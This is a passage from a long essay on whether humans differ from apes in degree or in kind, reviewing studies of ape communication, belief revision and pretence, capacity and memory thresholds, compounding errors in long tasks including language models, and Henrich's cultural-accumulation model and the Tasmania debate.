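In *Structure without semantics*, Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) ran the same procedure on random data. It should have produced a significant result about 5% of the time, but did so in 34.5% of simulations, and in 84.3% when the random data had gaps in the same places as the real data. They also shuffled the labels on the real calls 10,000 times. In 26% of these shuffles, the call types were at least as far apart on the map as with the original labels, so the original pattern could easily be due to chance.

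This removes most of the support for the original claim, but it doesn't establish that bonobos can't combine meanings. Each combination had only 5 to 18 observations, and Wartel and colleagues' test found no significant overall difference in circumstances among the call types, even with single calls included, so the data may be too thin to answer the question. Responses to combined calls are also hard to interpret. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* discusses a Japanese bird, the great tit, that combines an alert call with a call that summons others. Listeners then mob a predator, but they might do this because they have heard two separate messages from one place, with no grammar involved. Berthet and colleagues' study therefore hasn't narrowed the gap in language, although *Utterance evolution*, a review of animal communication, credits chimpanzees and bonobos with several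 other combinations in which the meaning changes.

### Evidence and pretence

Recent experiments on how chimpanzees weigh evidence have held up better so far. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees change their minds for good reasons. In the first experiment, as described in Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds*, chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda got a clue about which container held food and chose one. They then got a clue favouring a different container and chose again. Hearing something rattle was a weak clue and seeing the food was a strong one. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often when the weak clue came first.

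An animal could do this just by following the better clue, without reflecting on its beliefs. A later experiment is harder to explain that way. According to *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, 22 chimpanzees chose a location after hearing a rattle, before the experimenter showed them either a stone or a leaf there. Unlike the leaf, the stone could have made the noise, so the rattle was no longer evidence of food. In a visual version, the chimpanzees saw food through blurry glass and then discovered either a picture of an apple or a clear screen. They switched to the other location more often when the discovery had undermined their evidence (χ² = 16.27, *p* < 0.001), and this held for both sight and sound.

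The leaf rules out the possibility that the chimpanzees simply avoided places containing something inedible. If they understood that the stone explained the noise, they were reasoning about how a piece of evidence bears on a belief, which is close to what Penn and colleagues reserve for humans. But everything in the task was visible or audible, so Penn and colleagues could still try to explain the result by learned perceptual cues. The ability doesn't seem to be common in animals. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) tested 39 dogs, 21 pigs and 36 two-year-old children on a different task, in which informants turned out to be unreliable. None of the three groups responded selectively.

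Chimpanzees may also manage a simple either-or inference, which would mean that some logical reasoning doesn't require language. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose between two cups and then offered to swap their choice for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees accepted more often when they hadn't seen where the food went, and they adjusted their choice when they learned what was in the other cup.

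Kanzi also took part in a study of pretence. Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, adapted the tea parties psychologists use with children. An experimenter pretended to pour juice into two empty cups, pretended to empty one of them, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* reports that he pointed to the right cup 68% of the time, without being rewarded for correct answers. When offered a choice between real and pretend juice, he chose the real juice 77.8% of the time, so he probably didn't believe that the empty cup was full. In a third experiment, with a pretend grape, he was right in 31 of 45 trials. He would score that well by guessing less than one time in a hundred.

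Daniel Povinelli, one of Darwin's three critics, isn't persuaded. He told Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?* that Kanzi might merely have noticed which cup the experimenter hadn't touched. It is hard to rule out every such explanation with one animal, especially one that has since died. The Harvard psychologist Paul Harris objected in Live Science that two-year-olds routinely invent their own pretend games, whereas Kanzi followed someone else's. There are anecdotes of apes inventing such games. *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?* mentions Viki, a chimpanzee raised by humans, who at 18 months pulled an imaginary toy by an imaginary rope. The experiment narrows the gap between apes and humans in following a pretence, at least for an ape with Kanzi's unusual education. It doesn't show whether other apes can follow one, or whether any ape pretends as freely as a child.

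### Was there one decisive ability?

Apes seem to have at least a simple form of many abilities that researchers once thought only humans had, yet no ape has learned to hold an ordinary conversation or follow a proof, no matter how long people have trained it. Humans therefore seem to differ from apes in degree on many separate skills, but in kind in what they achieve by combining them. Several researchers think a single new ability explains the difference.

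Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch proposed in 2002 that the only uniquely human part of language is recursion, which means putting a structure inside another of the same type. For example, "Mary thinks that it is raining" contains the sentence "it is raining". They held that the rest of the human conceptual system differs from that of animals only in quantity. If so, every human language should use recursion and no animal should be able to learn it. Cantlon and Piantadosi dispute both predictions. They cite linguists who have found languages without embedded sentences, and an experiment in which macaques learned to group symbols hierarchically after extra training. Crows did at least as well as the macaques. People from the Amazon and the United States grouped the symbols hierarchically without extra training, so the bias toward this kind of grouping is stronger in humans. Humans have limits too,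 and struggle to understand sentences like "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed".

A later version of the theory makes recursion more basic. The uniquely human ability is to join any two elements into a unit, which can then join with something else. On this account, a speaker builds "Wendy ate marshmallows" by combining "ate" with "marshmallows" and then adding "Wendy". Some proponents think that one mutation produced this ability. Critics reply that it isn't clear whether simple sentences have this hidden structure, and that the theory leaves much of language unexplained.

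Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2022) extended the idea beyond language. They argue that people store tunes, shapes and sequences as short mental programs, made of symbols and instructions such as "repeat". People should therefore find a pattern easy when a short program can describe it, and other primates should benefit much less. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that humans do better than other primates at geometry. But they object that nobody knows which programs animals can learn, or whether animals fail because they lack the right mental language or because they lack memory.

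Michael Tomasello thinks humans are unique in sharing goals and intentions with one another, which lets them take part in culture. Penn and colleagues quote his and Hannes Rakoczy's prediction that a child who survived alone on a desert island would grow up to think much like an ape. The theory also implies that young children should outperform apes mainly on social tasks. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they gave chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-olds the same tests. The children did much better than both apes on the social tests but about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical ones. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* also notes that captive chimpanzees often do as well as children on physical problems.

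Other results fit less well. Children aged three to five learned to pick out the odd block much faster than chimpanzees did, though this isn't a social task. Apes also have some of the social abilities they were supposed to lack. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* describes an eye-tracking study in which most of the 29 apes in the analysis looked first at the place where a mistaken person was about to search. This suggests that they expected the person to act on a false belief, though looking at the right place is a much more limited ability than explaining why the person would search there.

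Two experiments conflict on whether chimpanzees reconsider a choice when another individual disagrees. O'Madagain and colleagues, in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, let apes and children choose the larger of two rewards, then showed them the rewards through lenses that made the sizes look different. The apes and the five-year-olds looked again before deciding. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, when a partner disagreed with their choice, the children looked again but the chimpanzees took no notice. That supports Tomasello. But in the fourth experiment in *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, chimpanzees took account of a competitor's choice. They changed their minds more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when it was the other way round. The effect was only just significant (*p* = 0.043), so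 the experiment needs repeating.

Cantlon and Piantadosi object more generally that each theory picks a different ability as the decisive one, and they can't all be right. Whether any of them is right matters for the argument about machines. If a single mutation produced recursion, then a very small change did open a gap in kind, and the third step would have its best possible example. The fourth step would then be harder to defend, because having more neurons and faster signals than a brain wouldn't by itself give a machine a new ability of that sort. Somebody would have to explain what ability could differ from recursion in the way that recursion differs from whatever apes do without it.

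## How a small increase in capacity can open a new kind of ability

Cantlon and Piantadosi think evolution gave humans a general increase in information capacity, and that language, mathematics and other distinctively human abilities grew out of it without needing a decisive new ability. If they are right, more of the same hardware can produce a difference in kind, as the third step of the argument about machines claims. The fourth step would also be easier to defend, because a machine could have more capacity than a person.

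### One general increase

Cantlon and Piantadosi emphasize how well information passes between the parts of a mind. They argue that an animal that got better at social reasoning would gain little if the results couldn't reach its systems for memory and learning, so the increase in capacity had to be general. They attribute the increase to the extra neurons that humans produce before birth, and they think human evolution doubled capacity. Symbols then extended it further. For example, a child who knows the word "aunt" doesn't have to keep in mind the relations that define it.

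They describe the physical change as denser packing of neurons. This fits the neuron counts poorly, because humans stand out from other primates in their total number of neurons, not in density. The theory works just as well if the change is an increase in the total.

It makes three predictions:

1. Other animals should have some success at every ability that people have called uniquely human.
2. Species should differ measurably on simple tests of learning and memory.
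3. Small increases in capacity should sometimes produce large, qualitative changes in behaviour.

The experiments with apes and children fit the first two predictions fairly well, but they are a weak test of the theory, because someone who believes in a single decisive ability can accept that humans also learn faster and remember more. The third prediction matters most here because it connects differences of degree to differences in kind. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon says Darwin was right about degree, and that "the twist" is that these differences lead to differences in kind.

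### Three items and four

Cantlon and Piantadosi's simplest example is the sequence ABABAB... A learner that can hold only three items sees ABA. No group of letters has repeated yet, and the next letter could as easily be C as B, so the learner can only memorise what it saw. A learner that can hold four items sees ABAB and can notice that AB has occurred twice. It can replace the four letters with a rule, "AB, repeated", and use it to predict what comes next.

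Other patterns also need at least four items. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" has four terms. A nested pattern, in which some number of As is followed by the same number of Bs, looks the same as alternation at two items (AB) and differs from it at four (AABB).

Even a learner with room for just one item could continue the sequence in this example perfectly, by learning that B follows A and A follows B. But it would have to learn the links in CDCD from scratch. Room for a fourth item matters because it lets the learner find a rule that applies to other letters.

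Animals seem to differ in this way. In reversal learning, an animal learns to choose one object over another, and then the experimenter repeatedly switches which object is rewarded. Apes pick up a general strategy and adjust quickly to later switches, while prosimians, the group of primates that includes lemurs, learn a new association after each switch. The experiments don't establish that the two groups use different methods because they can hold different amounts of information.

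### Rules shorter than the data

The two researchers turned the idea into a computer model. Its learner looks for a short program, built from a small set of operations, that would generate the data. For the sequence *abbabbabb*, one program joins *b* to *b*, puts *a* in front, and repeats the result three times. A pattern exists for the learner only if some program is shorter than the sequence. Otherwise, storing the sequence item by item takes no more space, and the learner has no rule to extend.

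A crude count shows how this produces a threshold. Let every letter, number and operation cost one symbol. The program for *abbabbabb* is then

repeat(pair(*a*, pair(*b*, *b*)), 3),

which has seven symbols against nine letters, so it saves two. The program for *abbabb* also has seven symbols, but there are only six letters to describe, so a learner that sees just those six is better off memorising them. The shortest sequence with any pattern is *aaaa*, since "repeat *a* four times" has three symbols. With *aaa* the program is as long as the data.

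Cantlon and Piantadosi compared every possible sequence with the shortest program that could produce it, using a larger set of operations that included alternation, reversal and recursion. Programs shorter than the sequences themselves began to appear when the sequences reached about four or five items. Even an ideal learner limited to shorter sequences would find hardly any structure in the world.

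The exact threshold depends on how many symbols each operation adds to the program. In the crude count, ABAB needs a program of five symbols for four letters, so an alternating sequence has no pattern until it reaches six letters. An operation that alternates two letters could lower that threshold. The length of the shortest program always depends on the programming language, and for very short sequences the choice of language can decide the result. The model therefore makes a threshold plausible but gives little reason to place it at four.

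A threshold of exactly four items would also be a problem for the theory. Baboons tapped back sequences of four items, and trained chimpanzees recalled five numerals about as well as people do, so both species should meet the threshold. They may not be able to hold the items for long enough. Monkeys' memories in one standard task fade about three times as fast as humans' do, and pigeons' fade three times as fast as monkeys'. Or remembering four locations on a screen may be easier than comparing four items with one another. Either explanation would mean that capacity involves more than the number of items an animal can hold.

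### When children reach four

Children give the theory a natural test, because their capacity grows while their genes stay the same. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite one scheme in which children can explicitly represent one-term relations at age one, two-term relations at two, three-term relations at five and four-term relations at eleven. But they also suggest that children become able to represent rules across four items between the ages of three and five, at least six years earlier than in the scheme. They need the earlier date because they hold that children pull ahead of apes at around three.

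The two dates would be compatible if young children pack several items into one. A child who has the word "same" can label each of two pairs and then compare the two labels, while a child without the word would have to compare four objects. But this explanation makes the theory harder to test. Whenever a child or an animal succeeds earlier than its capacity should allow, a defender can say that it packed the items together. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that such recoding makes capacity difficult to measure, and that researchers still need causal evidence for its role.

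Their best developmental evidence is a correlation. Among children aged three to five, the ability to handle complex relations explained 80% of the age-related variation in understanding that other people can have false beliefs. That is a strong connection between two abilities that look quite different, but a third factor that also develops with age, such as language, could be improving both.

### A theorem about memory

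Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to a result from computer science, which they describe as a "quantum jump" in memory requirements. The result is about Turing machines that read an input of *n* symbols, keep notes on a separate tape and answer yes or no. A machine's memory is the number of squares it uses on the notes tape.

The result separates regular languages from all others. A language here is a set of strings, and it is regular if a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory can tell which strings belong to it. Strings in which A and B alternate form a regular language, because the machine only has to store the last letter. Strings of As followed by equally many Bs don't form one, because the machine has to count the As, and no fixed number of states is enough for every count.

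The theorem says that a machine recognises only regular languages if its memory *s*(*n*) grows more slowly than log log *n*, meaning that

*s*(*n*) / log log *n* → 0 as *n* grows.

Either the machine could do the same job without notes, or its memory use must reach at least a fixed fraction of log log *n* on some inputs of ever greater length *n*.

*Sublogarithmic Space*, a set of University of Waterloo course notes, gives a proof. It starts with the shortest input on which a machine uses *m* squares. The machine's condition at any moment consists of its internal state and its notes, and the number of possible conditions is at most exponential in *m*. Each boundary between input symbols has a list of the conditions the machine is in when its reading head crosses that boundary. No condition can appear more than twice in a list, once in each direction, or the machine would loop for ever. The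 number of possible lists is therefore at most about an exponential of an exponential of *m*.

If the input is longer than that, several boundaries must have the same list. You can then cut out the stretch between two of them without removing the place where the machine used its *m* squares, and the machine will behave as before on what remains. It would then use *m* squares on a shorter input, which contradicts the choice of the shortest one. So the input can't be that long, and *m* must be at least proportional to log log *n*.

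This threshold is very low. With logarithms to base 2, log log *n* is 4 for an input of 65,536 symbols and only 5 for one of 4.3 billion. Yet that order of memory is enough for a machine to recognize some non-regular languages. In one of them, each string lists all the binary numbers of a given length in order. A machine can check such a list by comparing each number with the next. It needs to store only its place within a number, which takes very little memory compared with the length of the list.

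Crossing the threshold doesn't yet let a machine handle nested structure. Ranjan, Chang and Hartmanis (1989), in *Space Bounded Computations*, show that a standard machine with log log *n* memory still cannot tell whether a run of *a*s is as long as the run of *b*s after it. With so little memory, a machine that sweeps across *n* identical letters must fall into a repeating cycle shorter than *n*. Every possible cycle length divides *n*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*), so if the run is *n*! letters longer, the machine ends in the same condition and can't tell the longer run from the original. To compare runs of any length, its memory has to grow in proportion to log *n*, enough to hold an ordinary counter. Memory proportional to (log *n*)² is enough for every context-free language, the class that includes nested phrases like those in human grammar.

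The theorem is correct, but it doesn't apply to the comparison between apes and humans. It describes how a machine's memory grows as inputs get longer, and a brain doesn't grow when a person hears a longer sentence. A machine with fixed memory recognises only regular languages, however large that memory is, so chimpanzees, people and data centres all belong to the same class by this test.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite the space hierarchy theorem, under which machines with more memory can solve more problems. This theorem has the same limitation. As Ranjan and colleagues state it, it applies only if the ratio between the larger and the smaller amount of memory grows without limit as inputs get longer. Cantlon and Piantadosi think human evolution doubled memory, and a doubling doesn't meet that condition.

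A defender could say that the theorem describes the procedure a mind follows, regardless of the size of the brain that runs it. People know a procedure for matching nested clauses that would work on sentences of any length with enough memory, and perhaps apes know no such procedure. But then the two species differ in their procedures, which is roughly what the single-ability theorists already claim. The ABAB example supports the theory better because it involves minds of fixed size, one of which is too small for the task.

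### Errors in a chain of steps

Capacity can also matter by making each step of a task more reliable. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the whole. The chance of finishing is *pⁿ*. Setting this equal to one half gives the number of steps that half of all attempts survive:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

When errors are rare, this is about 0.69 divided by the chance of an error, so a mind that makes errors half as often can manage a chain about twice as long.

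| Chance of getting each step right | Steps that half of attempts survive | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 | 0.003% | less than 1 in 10⁴⁵ |
| 0.99 | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 90% | 37% |

The rows differ only slightly in how well a mind does one step, but on long tasks this difference of degree alone produces what is, in practice, a difference in kind. The increase from 0.99 to 0.999 would hardly show on a test of single steps. On a task of 1,000 steps, a mind in the bottom row succeeds more than a third of the time, while a mind in the top row would keep failing for longer than the universe has existed.

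This example also extends beyond humans more easily than the ABAB example does, because a mind can gain the ability to find patterns only once, while there is always a longer chain of steps to complete. A machine that made one error in a million steps would have an even chance of completing about 693,000 steps in a row without an error.

All of this depends on two assumptions: the chance of an error stays the same throughout, whatever happened earlier, and nobody corrects mistakes. Correction changes the result enormously. Suppose a mind gets 90% of steps right, checks each one, catches nine in ten of its errors and redoes those steps until they pass. If it never rejects a correct step, the share of accepted steps that are right rises to

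0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.989,

and half of all attempts now survive about 63 steps instead of 7. A mind that caught every error could finish a chain of any length, given time. Mathematicians make plenty of slips, but they reread their work and show it to colleagues. The gap in kind may therefore depend more on whether a mind can check a step than on how often it gets the step right first time.

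*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and tests its assumptions on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Each model was given a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. Every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of these made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

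Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models had more text to process and partly because of their own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of previous turns, making every answer correct in some versions and inserting errors in others. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. When earlier errors make later ones more likely in this way, a model completes fewer steps than the formula predicts. Larger models lasted longer but were still sensitive to earlier mistakes. Models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer were not, and GPT-5 with this kind of reasoning completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

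Compounding errors would also affect animals differently than a lack of room would. A chimpanzee that managed each stage of a puzzle box 70% of the time would complete two stages in 49% of attempts and three in 34%, so it would still sometimes solve the longer puzzle. In the puzzle-box experiment described earlier, some children learned the third stage but no chimpanzees or monkeys did. This suggests a limit on how much an animal can take in rather than accumulated errors, although the experiment tested too few chimpanzees and monkeys to tell.

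### Whether the threshold is in the task

Gradual improvement in a mind can produce a sudden change in results. If a task has ten steps and the tester gives credit only for a perfect run, improving from 80% to 95% accuracy on each step raises the pass rate from 11% to 60%. Someone who saw only the pass rate might think a new ability had appeared. When artificial networks get larger, the same question arises of whether a sudden change in results reflects a new ability.

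The task can also create a threshold. *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (Reindl, Seed and colleagues, 2025) questions some of the main evidence for a gap in memory, which comes from experiments where animals take hundreds or thousands of trials to tell short sequences apart. In one experiment, bonobos had to press one button after a screen turned blue and then yellow, and another after any other order. They hadn't learned this after 2,400 trials. Reindl and colleagues point out that the order had no meaningful connection to the buttons, and that the animals may never have realised that order mattered.

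In one task, the order of events had a physical consequence. An experimenter drops a ball of paper and a reward into an opaque tube. If the paper goes in first, it blocks the tube and the reward stays within reach, but if the reward goes in first, it falls through into a box. In a second version, the same order predicts a reward in a separate container, so the connection is just as reliable but makes no physical sense.

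No chimpanzee passed within the 300 trials allowed, though one passed after 324, and too few completed the second version for any comparison. Reindl and colleagues admit that the task also demanded a lot of self-control and working memory. The results for people are more informative. People did better when the order made physical sense, and when it didn't, children found the task hard until age ten or eleven.

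A nine-year-old can hold two items in mind, so failing a test of two-item sequences doesn't show that someone lacks room for two. The same caution applies to bonobos and to relational matching, where four-year-olds who normally fail can pass after practising a simpler matching task, without verbal instruction. These results weaken the evidence for how much greater human capacity is, but they don't refute the theory that it is greater.

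### Whether capacity alone gives grammar

Those who believe in one decisive ability object, more basically, that extra memory lets a mind apply a rule to longer inputs but doesn't supply the rule. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* quotes Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky as saying that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite". On their view, a creature can either combine words without limit or not combine them at all. The paper replies that limited abilities can be forerunners of unlimited ones. On one view, for example, children can at first keep track of a few objects and later, with the help of language, learn to count without end.

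Cantlon and Piantadosi's model suggests another reply. An unlimited rule needn't be longer than a limited one, because "keep repeating" is at least as short as "repeat five times". A learner that prefers short rules could therefore learn an unlimited rule from finite data, without going through an infinite series of steps.

But the learner in the model starts with the operations it needs, including one that joins two elements into a unit, which Chomsky's followers think only humans can do. The model shows that a learner with this operation needs enough memory to use it, but not that more memory would give the operation to an ape. Piantadosi and Yang (2022), in *Reply to Kodner et al*, defended a similar model, which learns recursive structures from examples, against critics who they said had misunderstood it. That model also doesn't explain where an animal would get the operations. The best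 evidence that other animals already have them is still the macaques and crows that learned to group symbols hierarchically.

Memory also varies in ways other than size. According to *The recursive grammar of mental time travel*, people can follow some recursive structures no matter how long they get. A listener has little trouble with "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat that stole the cheese", because each part is finished before the next begins. Nested structures are harder because the listener has to keep every unfinished part in mind.

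Even when sequences keep several items waiting, the order in which those items return affects how difficult the sequence is. In *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025) taught adults two kinds of sequence. In a centre-embedded sequence, items return in reverse order, like ABCCBA. In a cross-serial one, they return in the original order, like ABCABC. Adults learned both but found cross-serial sequences easier, even though formal language theory ranks them as more complex. The two examples contain the same number of items, so that number can't explain the difference.

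*Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* offers a rival account that poses a similar problem for the theory. Chimpanzees, macaques and dogs can learn hundreds of links between signs and things. The paper proposes that humans may be special in treating such links as reversible, so that someone who learns what a sign means can also go from the meaning back to the sign. Reversing a link involves the same two items as learning it, so if animals that have learned hundreds of links still can't reverse them, a lack of capacity is unlikely to be the reason.

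Nobody seems to have published a formal reply to Cantlon and Piantadosi, though other researchers have begun to use their idea. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* measures the entropy of sequences of marks made by hunter-gatherers in Central Europe. Entropy limits how much information the marks could have carried, and theirs was comparable to that of the earliest protocuneiform, the forerunner of Mesopotamian writing. The paper infers that these people already had the information capacity to create a sign system like protocuneiform. If so, people had this capacity more than 30,000 years before anyone used it to develop writing, so a larger capacity can't by itself explain why writing appeared when it did.

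## Whether culture explains the gap better than brains do

If people were capable of writing more than 30,000 years before anyone invented it, something other than their brains delayed the invention. Several researchers attribute most of the difference between a modern adult and an ape to cumulative culture rather than to the brain. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares cumulative culture to a ratchet, because groups keep their improvements and build on them. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* adds that a cumulative culture can contain behaviour that no one could invent alone.

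The Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich also argues, in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, that the human brain tripled in size over two million years because people needed to acquire, store and organise cultural knowledge. In the usual account, large brains came first and made culture possible. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes furthest, arguing in her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets* that children learn even some basic ways of thinking, such as imitation and working out what others have in mind, from the people around them.

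If these researchers are right, the third step of the argument about machines gives the brain too much credit.

### Stranded explorers and a long delay

The best-known evidence for this view comes from explorers who died where local people lived well. In *Culture*, Boyd describes Sir John Franklin's 1845 expedition in search of the Northwest Passage. Franklin was an experienced Arctic traveller and his expedition was large and well equipped, but ice trapped it through two winters and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. The Central Inuit have raised children in the same region for at least 700 years.

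On another expedition, across Australia, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food and ate nardoo seeds, which are toxic and hard to digest unless people process them properly. Burke and Wills died. King survived because the Yantruwanta, a local Aboriginal people, took him in for several months.

Intelligence alone may not be enough to work out such techniques. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over the years, so a clever cook who skipped a step to save time would notice nothing wrong.

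These cases are good evidence that a human brain alone isn't enough to survive in an unfamiliar place. They are weaker evidence about apes, because everyone in them had a human brain. Franklin's crew was also a hard test, since 129 men in one place need far more food than a few families who move around.

Human brains reached roughly their present size hundreds of thousands of years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, point out that in the last 60,000 years humans have come to occupy a wider range than any other land species. Unlike ants, they did this without splitting into new species, because people in the Arctic could invent kayaks and snow houses while people elsewhere invented other things. *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density* reports no evidence that differences in brain size,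 brain shape or inborn ability explain any of the pattern of cultural change over the last 50,000 years.

People with the same kind of brain made both stone blades and spacecraft. A baby from 40,000 years ago would presumably learn algebra if it grew up today, though nobody can test this.

### When a group gains or loses skill

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents a mathematical model of when knowledge accumulates. In it, each of *N* people in a group learns a skill, such as making nets, by trying to copy the most skilled person. The most common result falls short of that person's skill by an amount α, but results vary with a spread β. Most learners end up worse than the person they copied, though a lucky few end up better.

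Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the better side. Two facts about this curve give the result. The best of *N* people is better than the average person by about β ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. And the average copy falls short of the best person by α − 0.577β, a little less than the commonest copy does, because the few very good copies pull the average up. In each generation, the group's average skill therefore changes by

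β ln *N* − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill grows only if this is positive, which requires

*N* > exp(α/β − 0.577).

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to learn from others. The table gives the number of learners needed at several values, and what would happen to the skill in a group of 300.

| α/β | Learners needed for growth | Change per generation in a group of 300 (in units of β) |
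|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +1.28 |
| 6 | 227 | +0.28 |
| 7 | 616 | −0.72 |
| 8 | 1,674 | −1.72 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −2.72 |

Raising the ratio by one multiplies the number of learners needed to maintain a skill by about 2.7. A group of 300 slowly loses a skill with a ratio of 7 but improves one with a ratio of 6. The group could get from 7 to 6 by reducing its copying loss by just 14%. It would also benefit from making more varied mistakes, since a larger β gives it more chances of a lucky improvement.

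In the model, therefore, a difference of degree can become a difference in kind in another way. This threshold applies to a group over many generations, rather than to a single mind like the capacity thresholds discussed earlier. Two groups whose members learn almost equally well could end up with very different technology, because one group's skills grow while the other's decay.

Henrich instead used the model to ask what happens when *N* changes, assuming that all human groups have the same mental abilities. He suggested, for instance, that Neanderthals, whose brains were about as big as ours, may have had different technology because their groups were smaller or less sociable.

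Applying the model to apes means changing α and β instead. If some skill had an α/β ratio of 6 for humans and 12 for chimpanzees, the chimpanzees would need about 91,000 learners in contact with one another, far more than any chimpanzee community has. Nobody has measured these ratios, so the example only illustrates how sharply poorer copying can raise the number of learners that cumulative culture requires.

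### Tasmania and the critics

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, a Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared.

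Henrich estimated that Tasmania had 4,000 inhabitants, of whom about 800 would be learning a typical skill. In the model, that many people can maintain skills with a ratio up to about 7.3 but gradually lose harder ones. This would explain why bone tools disappeared while stone tools improved slightly. A cold climate doesn't seem to explain the losses. People in Tierra del Fuego, which is further from the equator, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps using seven different tools. The Fuegians also stayed in contact with larger groups on the mainland.

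Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account. They note that bone points are the only things Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. To make one, you break a long bone and rub the end on a rough surface. This is easier than weaving a basket or building a waterproof shelter, both of which Tasmanians continued to do. If isolation destroyed the hardest skills first, it is strange that this one disappeared. Henrich's list of missing technology is much longer, but it includes things that Tasmanians may never have had.

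Critics also object that people don't all copy the most skilled person. Many studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. In computer simulations where everyone copies a parent, or everyone copies the majority, larger groups don't become more skilled.

In his original paper, Henrich had considered what happens if a fraction *p* of learners copy the best person and the rest copy a parent. He found that skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. His equation in effect assumes that children lose no skill when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as other learners do, the threshold rises by at most a factor of 1/*p*, because the learners who copy the best person could still improve the skill if there were enough of them. The result depends on some people copying the successful, which isn't a demanding assumption. Henrich, Boyd and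 colleagues cite evidence in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people often learn first from their parents and then from anyone who does better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters.

The evidence from outside Tasmania is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested the effect of population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Two linked larger populations to more complex tools. One covered 10 societies in Oceania, and the other covered 45 food-producing societies. The other six studies found no such effect, and four of those found a link only with environmental risk. Henrich and colleagues reply that the studies with negative results counted the people in each group, but the model is about how many people share information.

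Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, show how much this distinction could matter. In their simulation, an isolated group of 200 people had 40 tools on average. When it had contact with a group of 400, it had about 135, as many as an isolated group of roughly 370, even though hundreds of time steps usually passed before anyone moved from one group to the other. An archaeologist would probably find no trace of such rare contact.

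This defence makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can blame any negative result on unrecorded contact. It also weakens the two positive results, which relied on rough measures of contact or none. Researchers don't agree on how to define an effective cultural population. Migration increases it in the simulation but not under the definitions in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*.

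For the comparison with apes, the quality of copying matters more than the number of learners, and experiments support the importance of copying quality more directly. In laboratory studies, people pass problems or objects, such as paper airplanes and baskets, from one participant to the next. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, improvements were more likely to accumulate when participants could use teaching or language, and also when groups were larger or partly connected, so the effect of population size has some support too. But the participants were modern people, and the experimental "generations" weren't real ones.

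### Apes raised among people

If culture explains most of the gap, an ape that grew up with access to human culture should acquire much of it. People have raised several apes this way, and even the bonobo Kanzi never mastered full human language. John King had only a few months to learn from an Aboriginal group, but he could have understood an explanation of how to prepare nardoo. A human child raised in the same home as a chimpanzee soon learns far more than the chimpanzee does. Culture can't produce a mathematician unless the learner has the right kind of brain.

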